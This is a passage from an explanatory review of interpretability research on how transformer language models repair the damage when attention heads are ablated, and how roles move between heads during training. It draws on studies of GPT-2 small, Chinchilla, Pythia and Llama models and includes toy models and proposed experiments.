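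$$\text{score}(u) = E(v_{u \mid S}) - E(v_u), \qquad E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $v_u$ lists the changes in every token's logit from ablating head *u* alone, and $v_{u \mid S}$ lists the changes from ablating *u* after the main heads *S* have been ablated. $E$ is the size of those changes, averaged over prompts. It weights each token by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model and subtracts the weighted average change $\bar v$, because raising every logit equally doesn't affect the probabilities. A head whose effect rises from 0.02 in the intact model to 0.10 after *S* is ablated scores 0.08, while a head that is important throughout, with an effect that rises from 0.50 to 0.51, scores 0.01.

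They tested the method by using it to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name-movers, then checking where Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads ranked. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | When it measures each head | AUC |
|---|---|---|
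| Ablating each head alone | Intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact model | 0.67 |
| Size of the ablation effect | After ablating the name-movers | 0.76 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.94 |

Even with an AUC of 0.94, the top of the list can contain many heads that aren't backups, because only eight of the 141 heads are. CoAx's top eight included four of the backups, and its top 20 included six. Dividing the two effects, instead of subtracting one from the other, put all eight in the top 20 and gave an AUC of 0.98. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default because their theory applies to it directly and because dividing by a very small effect can give unstable results.

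They checked several other explanations for the result:

- The ranking could reflect general damage to the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in layer and in the damage they caused. Ablating those sets in place of the name-movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.
- CoAx could simply favour late layers, where all the backups are. Among heads in layers 9 to 11 only, its AUC was still 0.91.
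- The type of ablation could matter. Replacing outputs with averages, with values from other inputs or with random values gave AUCs between 0.96 and 0.97.

A harder problem is that Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name-movers, which CoAx also ablates. Agreement between their list and CoAx's results could partly reflect this shared step. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating the name-movers. They selected heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but have weak direct effects in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were also on Wang and colleagues' list. CoAx identified the five with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for ablating each head alone.

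The second list also shows that researchers can find backups in the intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the final position gave an AUC of 0.96 against the original eight. This works only because the name-mover role is already well understood. CoAx needs no description of the role, but researchers must specify which heads to ablate, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name-movers lowered its AUC to 0.74.

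CoAx was worse at predicting how much individual heads repair. Gong and colleagues measured repair by ablating a set of main heads, holding one other head at its normal output and recording the extra damage. They tested four roles in GPT-2 small, with three kinds of prompt each. CoAx's ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is too weak to identify which heads do the repairing.

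### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards models that can do without any one part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in another model trained without dropout, so it is not unique to GPT-2 small and does not require dropout.

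They studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt they measured every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token, then ablated one whole attention layer, rather than a single head, at the final position and measured the direct effects again. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

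In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the model usually compensates for only part of the ablated layer's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues also found a different kind of repair in the late MLP layers. In the intact model, many of these layers lowered the logit of the preferred token, partly undoing what attention layers had added. The researchers call this erasure, and it resembles what the negative name-movers do in GPT-2 small. After the ablation, the layers lowered the logit less.

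To measure the total response, they ablated each layer on every prompt and added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the logit lost to the ablation. The response never fully restored the logit after layer 13.

At layer 23, the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, which means the response was predictable but not necessarily complete. In earlier layers, other attention layers did more of the repair, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs erasing less. The strongest and most regular repair was therefore not the Hydra effect in the strict sense, where one attention layer makes up for another.

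Both kinds of repair can make an ablation harmless, but they imply different roles for the ablated layer. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit. If a later MLP always subtracts whatever that layer adds, the total is 0 with or without the layer, and the layer never influences the answer. If a later layer adds 1 only when the earlier one is missing, the total is 1 either way, but in normal use the earlier layer supplies the answer. Ablating the layer has zero total effect in both cases, so researchers need to measure direct effects to tell them apart.

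The result shows that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout could still have made GPT-2 small more redundant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may sometimes damage components and so favour models that can cope with the damage. They did not test this conjecture, which is relevant to why heads change during training.

### Copy suppression as a form of repair

McDougall and colleagues explained how the negative name-movers repair damage in GPT-2 small. In copy suppression, a head lowers a word's logit more when earlier components predict that word more strongly. If researchers ablate the name-movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress its logit less, which offsets part of the loss. This repair doesn't require another head to take over the name-movers' role.

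To find how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A head's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the later heads. Suppose that a negative head goes from −1.0 to −0.4 and a backup goes from 0.1 to 0.5, and no other head changes. The repair is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the negative head supplies 60% of it although it still works against the right answer. The real negative heads supplied 39%. This fits Gong and colleagues' later figures, in which heads other than the backups supplied about half of the recovery.

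Backup heads respond to the same ablation in the opposite way. McDougall and colleagues combined the matrix that determines what a name-mover writes with the matrices that determine where later heads attend. When the name-movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name-movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise the logit difference.

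It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues tested whether these heads respond to the part of the name-movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", which could indicate that the answer is already there. When they removed only that part from what the later heads received, most backup heads barely changed, so those heads must respond mainly to something else in the name-movers' output. The negative heads did depend on that part, though not entirely.

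The negative heads can also compensate for each other. If (10,7) has already suppressed a word, less is left for (11,10) to suppress. When (10,7) is ablated, (11,10) therefore often makes up part of the lost suppression. This repair can lower the logit of the right answer, so self-repair doesn't always help the model do its task.

### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and for single heads. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, using a million tokens from the Pile for the Pythia models and smaller samples for some others, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest.

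Every model showed self-repair for some heads in its later layers, but the repair was incomplete and irregular. Ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit on average. On individual tokens, the repair ranged from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. Some heads in Pythia-410m with a sizeable direct effect, such as L20H14, showed no clear relation between that effect and the change in the logit after ablation. A single repair rate, such as 70%, would be wrong for most heads and tokens.

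Some of the repair comes from a step that contains no heads or neurons. Before converting the residual stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a scaling factor that grows with the stream's overall size. This is part of LayerNorm, the rescaling step mentioned earlier for GPT-2. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for slightly more. For a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no component comes later, Rushing and Nanda derived

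$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where *S* is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

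The rescaling has a much smaller effect on the logit difference, because it raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" together. With a logit difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds back only 0.07. The amount of repair a study finds therefore depends partly on whether it measures one logit or the difference between two.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they advise treating this as a rough figure. A few tokens with a tiny direct effect produced meaningless percentages, so they kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited every percentage to between 0 and 100. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which would be a different quantity because repair usually restores only part of the direct effect.

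This rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160m, the scaling factor shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on every token with zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head that had been helping can even raise the right token's logit. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation for their main results, but when they held LayerNorm's scaling fixed, CoAx's AUC rose to 0.98 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Rescaling therefore doesn't explain the backup heads, although it may have affected the exact losses.

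Individual neurons in the last MLP layer also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the loss of the neuron's subtraction anti-erasure, and they found that a small number of neurons accounted for much of it. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the strongest repairing neuron among 11,008 restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

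The paper does not give an overall share of self-repair due to neurons, because small changes in the setup could change the result. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts, and for one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. About 40% of neurons in the layer also changed slightly in both directions, so the contributions of the strongest few can add up to more than the layer's total repair.

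### Possible reasons for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda doubt that models learn all self-repair. Training never ablates heads the way researchers do, so ablation may produce internal values that no real text could. LayerNorm repair is a side effect of the arithmetic, and other forms of self-repair may be too.

One suggested explanation for the backup name-movers is the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer revises to reduce its errors. If the stream contains a signal that a name still needs copying, the first head that can copy the name does so and removes the signal. If researchers ablate that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. The later head would then be an ordinary name-mover that usually has nothing left to copy on this task.

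Two of Rushing and Nanda's observations support this. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The backup heads also began copying names when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. In other models, Rushing and Nanda found heads whose direct effect fell when the head's own output was added to its input, as expected if a head does less once its work is already done.

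But the hypothesis doesn't fit every role. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for induction and previous-token heads. Circuits with several dependent steps are also hard to explain this way, because a later head can't easily replace an S-inhibition head whose output the name-movers have already used. McDougall and colleagues' test is compatible with a separate signal that a name needs copying, but did not identify that signal.

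### Evidence from newer models

McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured models that are now several generations old. In 2026, Gong and colleagues extended their method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160m to Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model random token sequences that repeat once, which a model can continue with induction heads. In each model they ablated the four strongest induction heads, then ten more that CoAx had selected, and measured how much worse the model predicted the repeat.

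Ablating the ten selected heads did more damage than ablating ten random heads in all eight models. The total damage, including that from ablating the four induction heads, ranged from 1.9 times as much as with random heads in Pythia-160m to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. A method that finds backup heads should produce this result, but so could a method that finds heads that were important all along.

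Gong and colleagues' comparison with methods that use only the intact model suggests that much of the effect may come from such heads. In three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads selected by ablating each one alone did more damage than removing those selected by CoAx. Heads selected by the best gradient-based score did on average 6.9 times as much damage as random heads, compared with 6.7 times for CoAx. CoAx's large advantage in GPT-2 small therefore did not carry over to induction in these models.

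The difference may come from the task. GPT-2 small has a known group of partly dormant name-movers, whereas nobody had identified backups in the other models before CoAx was applied. If induction heads have few dormant backups, as Rushing and Nanda's observation suggests, a second ablation would reveal little. The test measures the damage from ablating heads together, not how much of a lost logit the model restores, so it does not show whether the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured holds for newer models.

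## Why heads are replaced while performance holds

Tigges and colleagues called it plausible that self-repair helps to keep performance steady while heads change, and left the mechanism to future work. Yao and colleagues say that they have no explanation for the handovers they found. The explanation that the earlier results suggest has four steps:

1. Other heads in the model can already fill the role.
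2. When the head that fills the role weakens, these heads make up for the loss.
3. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, therefore hardly rises when the role moves to another head.
4. Some pressure, such as a penalty on large parameters, moves the role.

Spare heads and a tolerant loss explain why replacing heads would do little harm to performance, but not what causes the replacement. Nobody appears to have tested all four steps in one model, so the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks.

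### A role that moved among three bracket heads

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports another case in Pythia-1b, the model in which Yao and colleagues saw subject–verb agreement move from L15 H7 to L13 H7. Here the model reads a string of nested brackets and has to predict the next closing bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the right closing bracket is ")", because the round bracket is the last one still open.

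Ji and colleagues found a circuit of 26 components in the finished model. Its heads L7 H2, L7 H4 and L7 H5 belong to the stage that reads which type of bracket must close next. To see how much each head contributed earlier in training, the team zero-ablated each one separately at all 154 checkpoints, on strings with two types of bracket. The table shows how far the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one fell at five of those checkpoints. A negative number means that the model did better without the head.

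| Ablated head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7 H4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| L7 H5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| L7 H2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

Of the three heads, only L7 H4 helped at step 1,000. L7 H5 had a slightly larger effect than L7 H2 at step 3,000, and L7 H2 had the largest effect from step 5,000 on. During this handover, L7 H4 went from helping to hurting, back to helping, and then to hurting again. The table covers only five checkpoints, so it may miss other reversals. Ji and colleagues measured only each head's effect on the answer here, so the numbers don't show that the three heads did the same thing at each step.

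Performance was less stable than in the other cases. Pythia-1b learned the task gradually and only in part, and most of the changes among these heads came in the first 5,000 steps. On strings with four types of bracket, the finished model ranked the correct closing bracket first 59.5% of the time. This figure understates its performance, because 77% of the errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Later in training, the results were closer to those for the agreement task. The logit difference on the four-type strings was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at the end, while the circuit kept changing. On the two-type strings, Ji and colleagues needed 24 components to recover 80% of the logit difference at step 1,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end.

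### Self-repair happens in one pass, replacement over many steps

Self-repair happens while the model processes a single input, with its parameters fixed, and it disappears when researchers restore the ablated head. Replacement requires the parameters to change. L13 H7's score rose from 12% at step 5,000 to 41% at step 18,000, over about 27 billion tokens of training.

Self-repair could still contribute to replacement by recruiting the successor. If head B already does more whenever head A does less, training might make B's extra contribution permanent. But B can respond to A within one pass only if B is in a later layer. This rules out recruitment in two of the three known handovers:

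| Task and model | Old head | New head | Could the new head respond to the old one in the same pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Pythia-160m | (5,9) | (11,0) | Yes |
| Agreement, Pythia-1b | L15 H7 | L13 H7 | No, it is in an earlier layer |
| Brackets, Pythia-1b | L7 H4 | L7 H5 and L7 H2 | No, they are in the same layer |

Through self-repair, other components might also compensate for the old head's decline until the successor has grown, even if the successor itself doesn't respond. This is possible for the bracket heads, which have eight layers after them, but hardly possible for L15 H7, which is followed only by the final LayerNorm. That rescaling has little effect on the difference between two verbs. Agreement nevertheless stayed accurate while L15 H7 lost nearly all of its effect, so parameter updates must have kept the total steady.

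The growth of the successor, L13 H7, could instead have come first and displaced the old head, L15 H7. The old head receives the output of L13 H7, so it might have written less once L13 H7 supplied the subject's number. Researchers could check this by ablating L13 H7 at step 18,000 and measuring whether L15 H7 recovers its earlier effect with no further training. If it did, L15 H7 would have become a backup head. Yao and colleagues report no such test.

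### A toy model of a handover

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows that a role can move between two heads with no self-repair at all.

Head U contributes *u* to the answer and head V contributes *v*. The task needs *u* + *v* = 1, and training minimizes

$$(u+v-1)^2 + c\,(4u^2+v^2), \qquad c = 0.001$$

The first term is the task loss, which is zero for every split that adds up to 1, so 0.9/0.1 is as good as 0.2/0.8. The second term is a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters. For the same contribution, the penalty is four times as high for head U as for head V, as if U needed parameters twice as large.

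On the line *v* = 1 − *u*, the penalty in brackets equals 5*u*² − 2*u* + 1, which is lowest at *u* = 0.2. Suppose the model starts at 0.9/0.1 and uses gradient descent, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the split develops as follows:

| Step | *u* | *v* | Penalty 4*u*² + *v*² | Task loss without U | Task loss without V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
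| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1,700 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 8,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The task loss with both heads present never exceeds 0.000004, compared with 1 when both are missing, so a researcher who tracked only performance would not notice the replacement. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that V hardly mattered at step 0 and that U hardly mattered at step 8,000.

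The model works at two speeds. If the total is too low, each step of training removes 40% of the shortfall. The penalty, by contrast, closes only 0.05% of the remaining distance to the 0.2/0.8 split per step:

$$u_n \approx 0.2 + 0.7\,(1-0.0005)^n$$

Training therefore corrects the total about 800 times faster than it changes the split between the heads. Head V grows because each small drop in *u* leaves the total slightly short, and the next updates correct the shortfall. Head V never responds to head U's output itself.

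Adding self-repair would make the old head easier to lose, but it would also weaken the training pressure to build up a new one. Suppose a later component restores 70% of any shortfall, roughly the rate that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers of their model. A drop of 0.1 in *u* would then raise the task loss by 0.0009 instead of 0.01, so the gradient opposing the drop would be about 11 times weaker. The gradient that makes *v* grow comes from the same shortfall, so it would weaken by the same factor.

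The penalty was chosen to produce a handover, so the toy model can't show that real handovers happen this way. The toy model also stops changing when it reaches 0.2/0.8. A role that passes through several heads, as in the bracket task, would need a penalty that changes as the rest of the model learns.

### Evidence for spare heads

Studies that remove heads permanently give the broadest evidence. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), researchers in 2019 could remove 70% to 90% of the heads in BERT, a language model from Google, with little loss of performance. A translation model kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads. Models therefore have more heads than some tasks need, but the surplus heads may do nothing useful for the task, so these results don't show that they could take over a particular role.

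Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a task that only induction heads could solve well. The model saw two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another picture of one of the two characters. It had to give the matching label. They assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the model could not memorize the pairings and had to look back at the examples.

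The trained model reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer showed some induction behaviour. Singh and colleagues then compared three tests:

- Ablating one second-layer head had almost no effect on accuracy, except for Head 3, the strongest, which lowered it by about one percentage point.
- Keeping only Head 3 and ablating the other seven left accuracy at about 98%.
- Training a new model from the same starting parameters with only one second-layer head active gave near-perfect accuracy whichever head it was, but learning took longer.

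The seven weaker heads could therefore do together almost exactly what Head 3 did alone. The third test matters most for replacement, because it shows that any of the eight heads can learn the role during training. This redundancy arose without dropout, which Singh and colleagues did not use. The previous-token heads were redundant too. The model had three, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads, so a replacement induction head would not necessarily need a new previous-token head to supply its input.

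This is evidence of redundancy but not of replacement, because Singh and colleagues report no case of Head 3 losing its role to another head in normal training. Their model was also trained on only one simple task, so its heads had no other function that might compete with induction.

It is hard to predict from such tests which head would take over. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and became the strongest when all eight trained together, but Head 1, which emerged second in the full model, was the third slowest on its own. Singh and colleagues suggested that later heads might learn to correct the errors Head 3 still made, and found mixed evidence. When Head 3 worked alone, it got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads did not seem to do especially well on those. But when the researchers gave every head perfect attention, Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two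 of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 almost never got those two wrong.

The agreement circuit raises the same difficulty. L13 H7 took over from L15 H7, even though at step 2,000 L13 H7 had almost no effect and L15 H2, then the second-strongest head, looked like the obvious successor. A head's early ability to fill a role evidently does not determine whether it takes over that role.

### How strongly the loss resists a change

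In the toy model, the task loss is constant along the line *u* + *v* = 1. Ji and colleagues measured the shape of the loss in Pythia-1b using singular learning theory, which describes a trained model by how far its parameters can move without changing its predictions. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. As the allowed loss $\epsilon$ decreases, the volume of parameter settings that meet it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$.

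Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (*u* + *v*)², the toy model's task loss with a target of 0 instead of 1. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. With the loss *u*² + *v*², where neither parameter can make up for the other, these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. When heads can freely make up for one another, the group's coefficient should therefore be well below the sum of its members' coefficients.

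Their test covered the eight heads in layer 0, which help encode the brackets, but not the layer-7 heads that exchanged a role. At the end of training, the estimate for the group was 3.90 and the separate estimates for the heads added up to 4.14, a gap of 5.8%. At steps 8,000 and 32,000, the gap was about 2%. On brackets from natural text, it was under 1% and within the margin of error.

The small gap seems to show that the heads can hardly trade contributions, but the estimate would be small in either case. For a loss shaped like a parabola, it equals

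$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\,\mu_i}{1+s\,\mu_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the steepness of the loss in direction *i*, and *s* sets how finely the measurement separates steep directions from flat ones. When *s* is very large, every direction that raises the loss counts as ½, so *q* reveals how many directions are free. When *s* is small, *q* is proportional to the total steepness, which is the same for a group as for its members added together. Ji and colleagues used *s* = 10 for this comparison and report that their estimates still follow total steepness up to about that value. In the toy model, the steepness is 2 for each head alone, and 4 and 0 for the two directions of the pair. The group's estimate is half the sum when *s* is very large but 94% of it when *s* is 0.033. A gap of 6% is therefore compatible with a perfectly flat valley and with hardly any flatness at all.

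Their ablations show more clearly how redundant the layer-0 heads were. The table compares the fall in the logit difference from zero-ablating all eight heads at once with the sum of the falls from zero-ablating each one separately.

| Training step | All eight together | Sum of separate ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

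At step 32,000, removing any one of these heads did almost no harm, but removing all eight eliminated most of the model's logit difference of 3.55. By the end of training, the two effects were close in size, so the heads had become much less redundant while the logit difference was the same. Spare capacity evidently changes during training, and a role that could have moved to another head with little loss at step 32,000 might not have been able to at step 143,000.

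The size of the joint effect depends on how the heads are ablated, though. In a separate test on the finished model, zero-ablating the eight heads lowered the logit difference by 1.78, but replacing their outputs with the average for each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the drop under zero ablation therefore came from removing an average signal that did not depend on the particular brackets.

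Ji and colleagues also measured how much small random changes to a component's parameters disturbed the predictions. For a typical component, the average disturbance fell by a factor of about nine before rising again late in training. This suggests that the loss became less sensitive to parameter changes in general, but it doesn't show that the loss was flat in the specific direction that moves a role from one head to another.

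Theory gives no general answer either, because whether training tolerates redundant heads depends on the task and the architecture. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with a single attention layer, in which redundant heads add random variation to the output. If the variation persists through training, the loss would favour fewer active heads, but the way the model normalizes attention can suppress it. The paper notes that in a different simplified task, regression from examples in the prompt, redundant heads eventually do no harm.

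### Possible pressures

Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, much like the penalty in the toy model. It would favour a head that can make the same contribution with smaller parameters. None of the studies of handovers measured whether the new head needed smaller parameters than the old one to make the same contribution.

The randomness of training may also explain why heads are replaced. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each update from a small random batch of data, so every update is partly noise. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) studied models that already fit their training data perfectly and continue to train with random errors added to the labels. Many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and the model can move among these solutions. The paper proved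 that the parameters stay near one solution only if a quantity called the implicit regularizer has no slope there along the set of perfect solutions. Otherwise, the noise drives the parameters away in the direction that lowers the regularizer.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes this as a steady drift along the set of solutions. With noisy labels, the drift lowers the sharpness of the loss, meaning its total curvature over all directions. For a learning rate $\eta$, sharpness falls by an amount of order $\eta^{0.4}$ over about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, a learning rate of 0.01 lowers sharpness by 0.16 in about 1,600 steps, and a learning rate of 0.001 lowers it by 0.06 in about 63,000 steps. This drift is slow compared with learning a task, as the handovers were.

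Noise and weight decay could favour different heads. Suppose each head's contribution in the toy model is proportional to the product of two parameters, with *u* = *ab*/2, *v* = *cd*, *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*. The sum of the squared parameters, which weight decay penalises, is then 4*u* + 2*v* and is lowest when V makes the whole contribution. The sharpness, which noise tends to reduce, is 2*u* + 4*v* and is lowest when U makes the whole contribution. To predict a handover, researchers would need to know which effect is stronger.

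The drift results may not carry over to language models, which never fit their training text perfectly. They are also trained with a different loss from the squared error in the 2019 proof, and usually with a modified version of SGD. Pythia models received new text at nearly every step, so their best parameter settings may also have kept changing.

A head could also lose its role because of changes elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues combined parameters from neighbouring checkpoints to find out why the predictions became more or less sensitive to each component's parameters. The component's own parameters accounted for 21% of the change in sensitivity, earlier parts of the model for 35%, and later parts for 44%. If later components stopped using a head's output, for example, the head would lose its effect on the answer without changing.

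Every head also works on all of the training text, so it might stop performing one role because another has become more useful. Nobody has tested this on the handovers described here. A single disruption to the whole model is a less likely cause. It may explain why the circuits spread out in the two copies of Pythia-410m when the training loss jumped, but the changes in Pythia-1b happened at different times. The bracket role moved mostly before step 5,000, and L13 H7 overtook L15 H7 only after step 8,000.

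### An experiment to test the explanation

Researchers found all of these handovers by comparing saved checkpoints. Singh and colleagues point out that such comparisons are correlational even when they include ablations, because they don't change how the model learns. To test the explanation, researchers would have to intervene in training just before a handover.

The handover from (5,9) to (11,0) in Pythia-160m suits a test of self-repair, because the successor is in a later layer. Researchers could take a checkpoint from just before the handover, ablate (5,9) and measure how much each later head's direct effect on the Greater-Than answer grows. They could not use the succession score, because it depends only on a head's parameters, which ablation doesn't change. The six later layers have 72 heads, so if each were equally likely to show the largest increase, (11,0) would do so by chance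 about 1.4% of the time. Repeating the test at much earlier checkpoints would show whether (11,0) could already compensate long before the handover or only once it had begun. Ablating other heads with a similar effect would show whether (11,0) responds to any damage or specifically to the loss of (5,9).

Even a positive result would show only that the successor was available. To find out whether the old head's decline causes the successor's growth, researchers would need to continue training with the old head disabled. Singh and colleagues built software for this, which can fix any head's output or attention throughout training. With L15 H7 held at zero from step 2,000 of Pythia-1b, the outcomes would point to different explanations:

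- If L13 H7 takes over earlier than it did in the original run, the loss of L15 H7 is enough to bring it forward.
- If L15 H2 takes over and keeps the role, the choice of successor depends on which head is strongest when the old one fails.
- If agreement doesn't recover, the model had less spare capacity than the explanation assumes.

A copy that restarts from the same checkpoint with nothing disabled would serve as a control, since restarting might itself disturb training.

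Researchers could also hold L13 H7 at zero and leave L15 H7 alone. If L15 H7 kept its role to the end of training, that would mean L13 H7's growth displaced it in the original run. If L15 H7 weakened anyway and a third head took over, something other than L13 H7 must have caused L15 H7 to lose the role.

The new head might not do the same job as the old one. In one run, Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the wrong label throughout training and left the other heads free. The model still learned the task, but by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Researchers would therefore have to check how the new head works as well as whether the model still answers correctly.

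## When continued training changes the algorithm

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160m kept one algorithm for the indirect object task while its heads changed, but continued training does not always preserve the algorithm. In small models, researchers have seen one algorithm replace another while the training data stayed the same. Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on new data, sometimes preserves the algorithm and sometimes reorganizes much of the model.

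### From copying a label to storing it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, returned to the task from their 2024 study of induction heads, in which a two-layer transformer labels a new drawing of one of two characters it has just seen. In 2024, the labels were random in every sequence. This time each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training, so the model could answer in two ways:

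- With in-context learning, it finds the earlier drawing of the same character and copies the label that follows it.
- With context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), it uses a stored link between the character and its label, finds that label in the sequence and copies it, whichever drawing it follows.

Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so telling them apart requires altered sequences. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. A "flip" test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then shows X again. In-context learning gives 25, and CIWL gives the stored label, 24. Early in training, the model mostly gave the in-context answer. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end of training the model always gave the stored label.

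In-context learning uses previous-token heads in layer 1 and induction heads in layer 2, which match the new drawing with the earlier one and copy its label. During the transition, the layer-1 heads began attending to the current token instead of the previous one. Singh and colleagues suspect these heads now turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, which layer 2 can match as before, but they could not check this directly.

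Mixing parameters from different checkpoints showed where the change happened. Earlier checkpoints with the final layer-2 parameters swapped in behaved like the originals, starting from the point where layer 2 had first formed its circuits. When layer 1 was frozen at one checkpoint and layer 2 came from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. The switch therefore happened in layer 1, while layer 2 did nearly the same computation throughout.

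Unlike in Pythia-160m, where different heads filled the same roles, the layer-2 heads here kept copying labels while the algorithm around them changed, so a copy score would not have revealed the change. A list of important layers would not have revealed it either, because the new strategy still depended on layer 1. When the researchers removed layer 1's influence on the layer-2 keys, accuracy on a test of CIWL fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%.

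### Why the temporary strategy appears

In-context learning eventually disappeared, but the model learned it more easily because context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) was also possible. When trained on data with random labels, which only in-context learning can predict, the model went through a long plateau. When Singh and colleagues gave it the final layer-2 parameters from the earlier run and held them fixed, it learned the task quickly. The two strategies share layer 2 but require different computations in layer 1, a mixture of cooperation and competition that Singh and colleagues call "strategy coopetition".

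Their toy model has four vectors. Vector *a* stands for the part that only in-context learning needs, *d* for the part that only CIWL needs, and *b* and *c* for the shared parts. Training minimizes

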